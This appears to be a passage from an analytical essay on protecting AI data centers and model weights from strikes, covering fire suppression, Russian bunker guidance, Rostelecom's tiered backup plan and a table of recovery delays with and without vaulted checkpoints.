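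Inside the halls, the main danger after a hit is fire, followed by the water used to fight it. Both damaged the AWS sites in the Gulf. Fireproof walls between groups of racks would limit the damage, as would sprinklers that open only where it is hot. Gas systems put out fires without wetting the servers, but they need a closed room, and a drone strike may have left a hole in the roof. Liquid cooling also helps, because the halls need little outside air and the operator can shut the vents as soon as smoke appears.

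Russia's recommendations combine nets, barriers, drone sensors and jammers with structures that shield the halls, cooling and power from blast and fragments. Experts put the added construction cost, including duplicate connections, at 5 to 10% of the site's cost, according to SecurityLab's *Серверы уходят в бункеры* (2026). The reference cluster costs $10 billion without its computers, so this protection would add $0.5 to $1 billion. The vault brings the total to $1 to $1.5 billion, about half of the low case for burying everything. The owner also avoids a year of delay and doesn't need a mountain next to a fjord, but the racks are far more exposed to missiles than they would be underground.

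### Rostelecom's three levels

Rostelecom's plan for its customers takes a similar approach, with three levels. The first is a backup data center that holds copies of the data. The second runs computing and services at several sites far apart. The third, for the most serious threats, is a buried data center expected to last 15 to 20 years, ServerNews reports. The company chooses the combination based on each customer's needs, location and budget, according to Kommersant, and is developing a modular design for the fertilizer maker PhosAgro that may or may not be underground.

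This order makes sense for an AI developer too. Copies are cheap enough that every developer should have them. With several sites, a developer can keep training after one is hit, and a buried hall can keep the model in use even if all of them are hit. But Rostelecom is planning for banks, ministries and factories, whose services need modest computing power. Its second level is much more expensive for a company that would need another 100 MW or more of AI chips.

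### What saved weights are worth to the defender

A rival can still stop training if only the weights, spares and core networking are protected. Kommersant's *Цели обработки данных* (2026) estimates that the October strikes on Yandex took out about 115 MW in a market that was already 150 to 200 MW short. The lost capacity is slightly more than the largest known training run draws, and a vault would not have kept such a run going.

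A vault shortens the delay after an attack, which is the time until the owner has working computers again plus the time to redo lost work. If an attack comes halfway through a 90-day run, a checkpoint saved in the vault reduces the training the owner has to repeat from 45 days to half an hour at most.

| What the owner has to wait for | Delay with a checkpoint | Delay without one | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
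| Moving to another cluster | 14 days | 59 days | 76% |
| Repairs with stored spares | 20 days | 65 days | 69% |
| New computers | 180 days | 225 days | 20% |
| New large transformers | 896 days | 941 days | 5% |

The first three waiting times are assumptions, and the last is Wood Mackenzie's average of 128 weeks. In a crisis, a government could probably seize a transformer much sooner. Even so, storing transformers may save far more time than storing weights. Stored weights are most useful to an owner who can run them elsewhere.

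With spares and a second cluster, the delay falls well below the six months in Delaney's forecast. The attacker has to destroy the chips, hall by hall and probably at more than one site, to cause a longer delay. Ramm likewise argues that only destroying the servers permanently disables a data center.

The vault matters even more once training is finished. A rival who fears a particular model has to strike before the run ends, because bombing the cluster afterwards would not destroy the weights in the vault. The owner could still run 10,000 copies from inside a mountain. That would probably not be enough for a decisive advantage, since a state that wanted millions of copies would again need large data centers on the surface.
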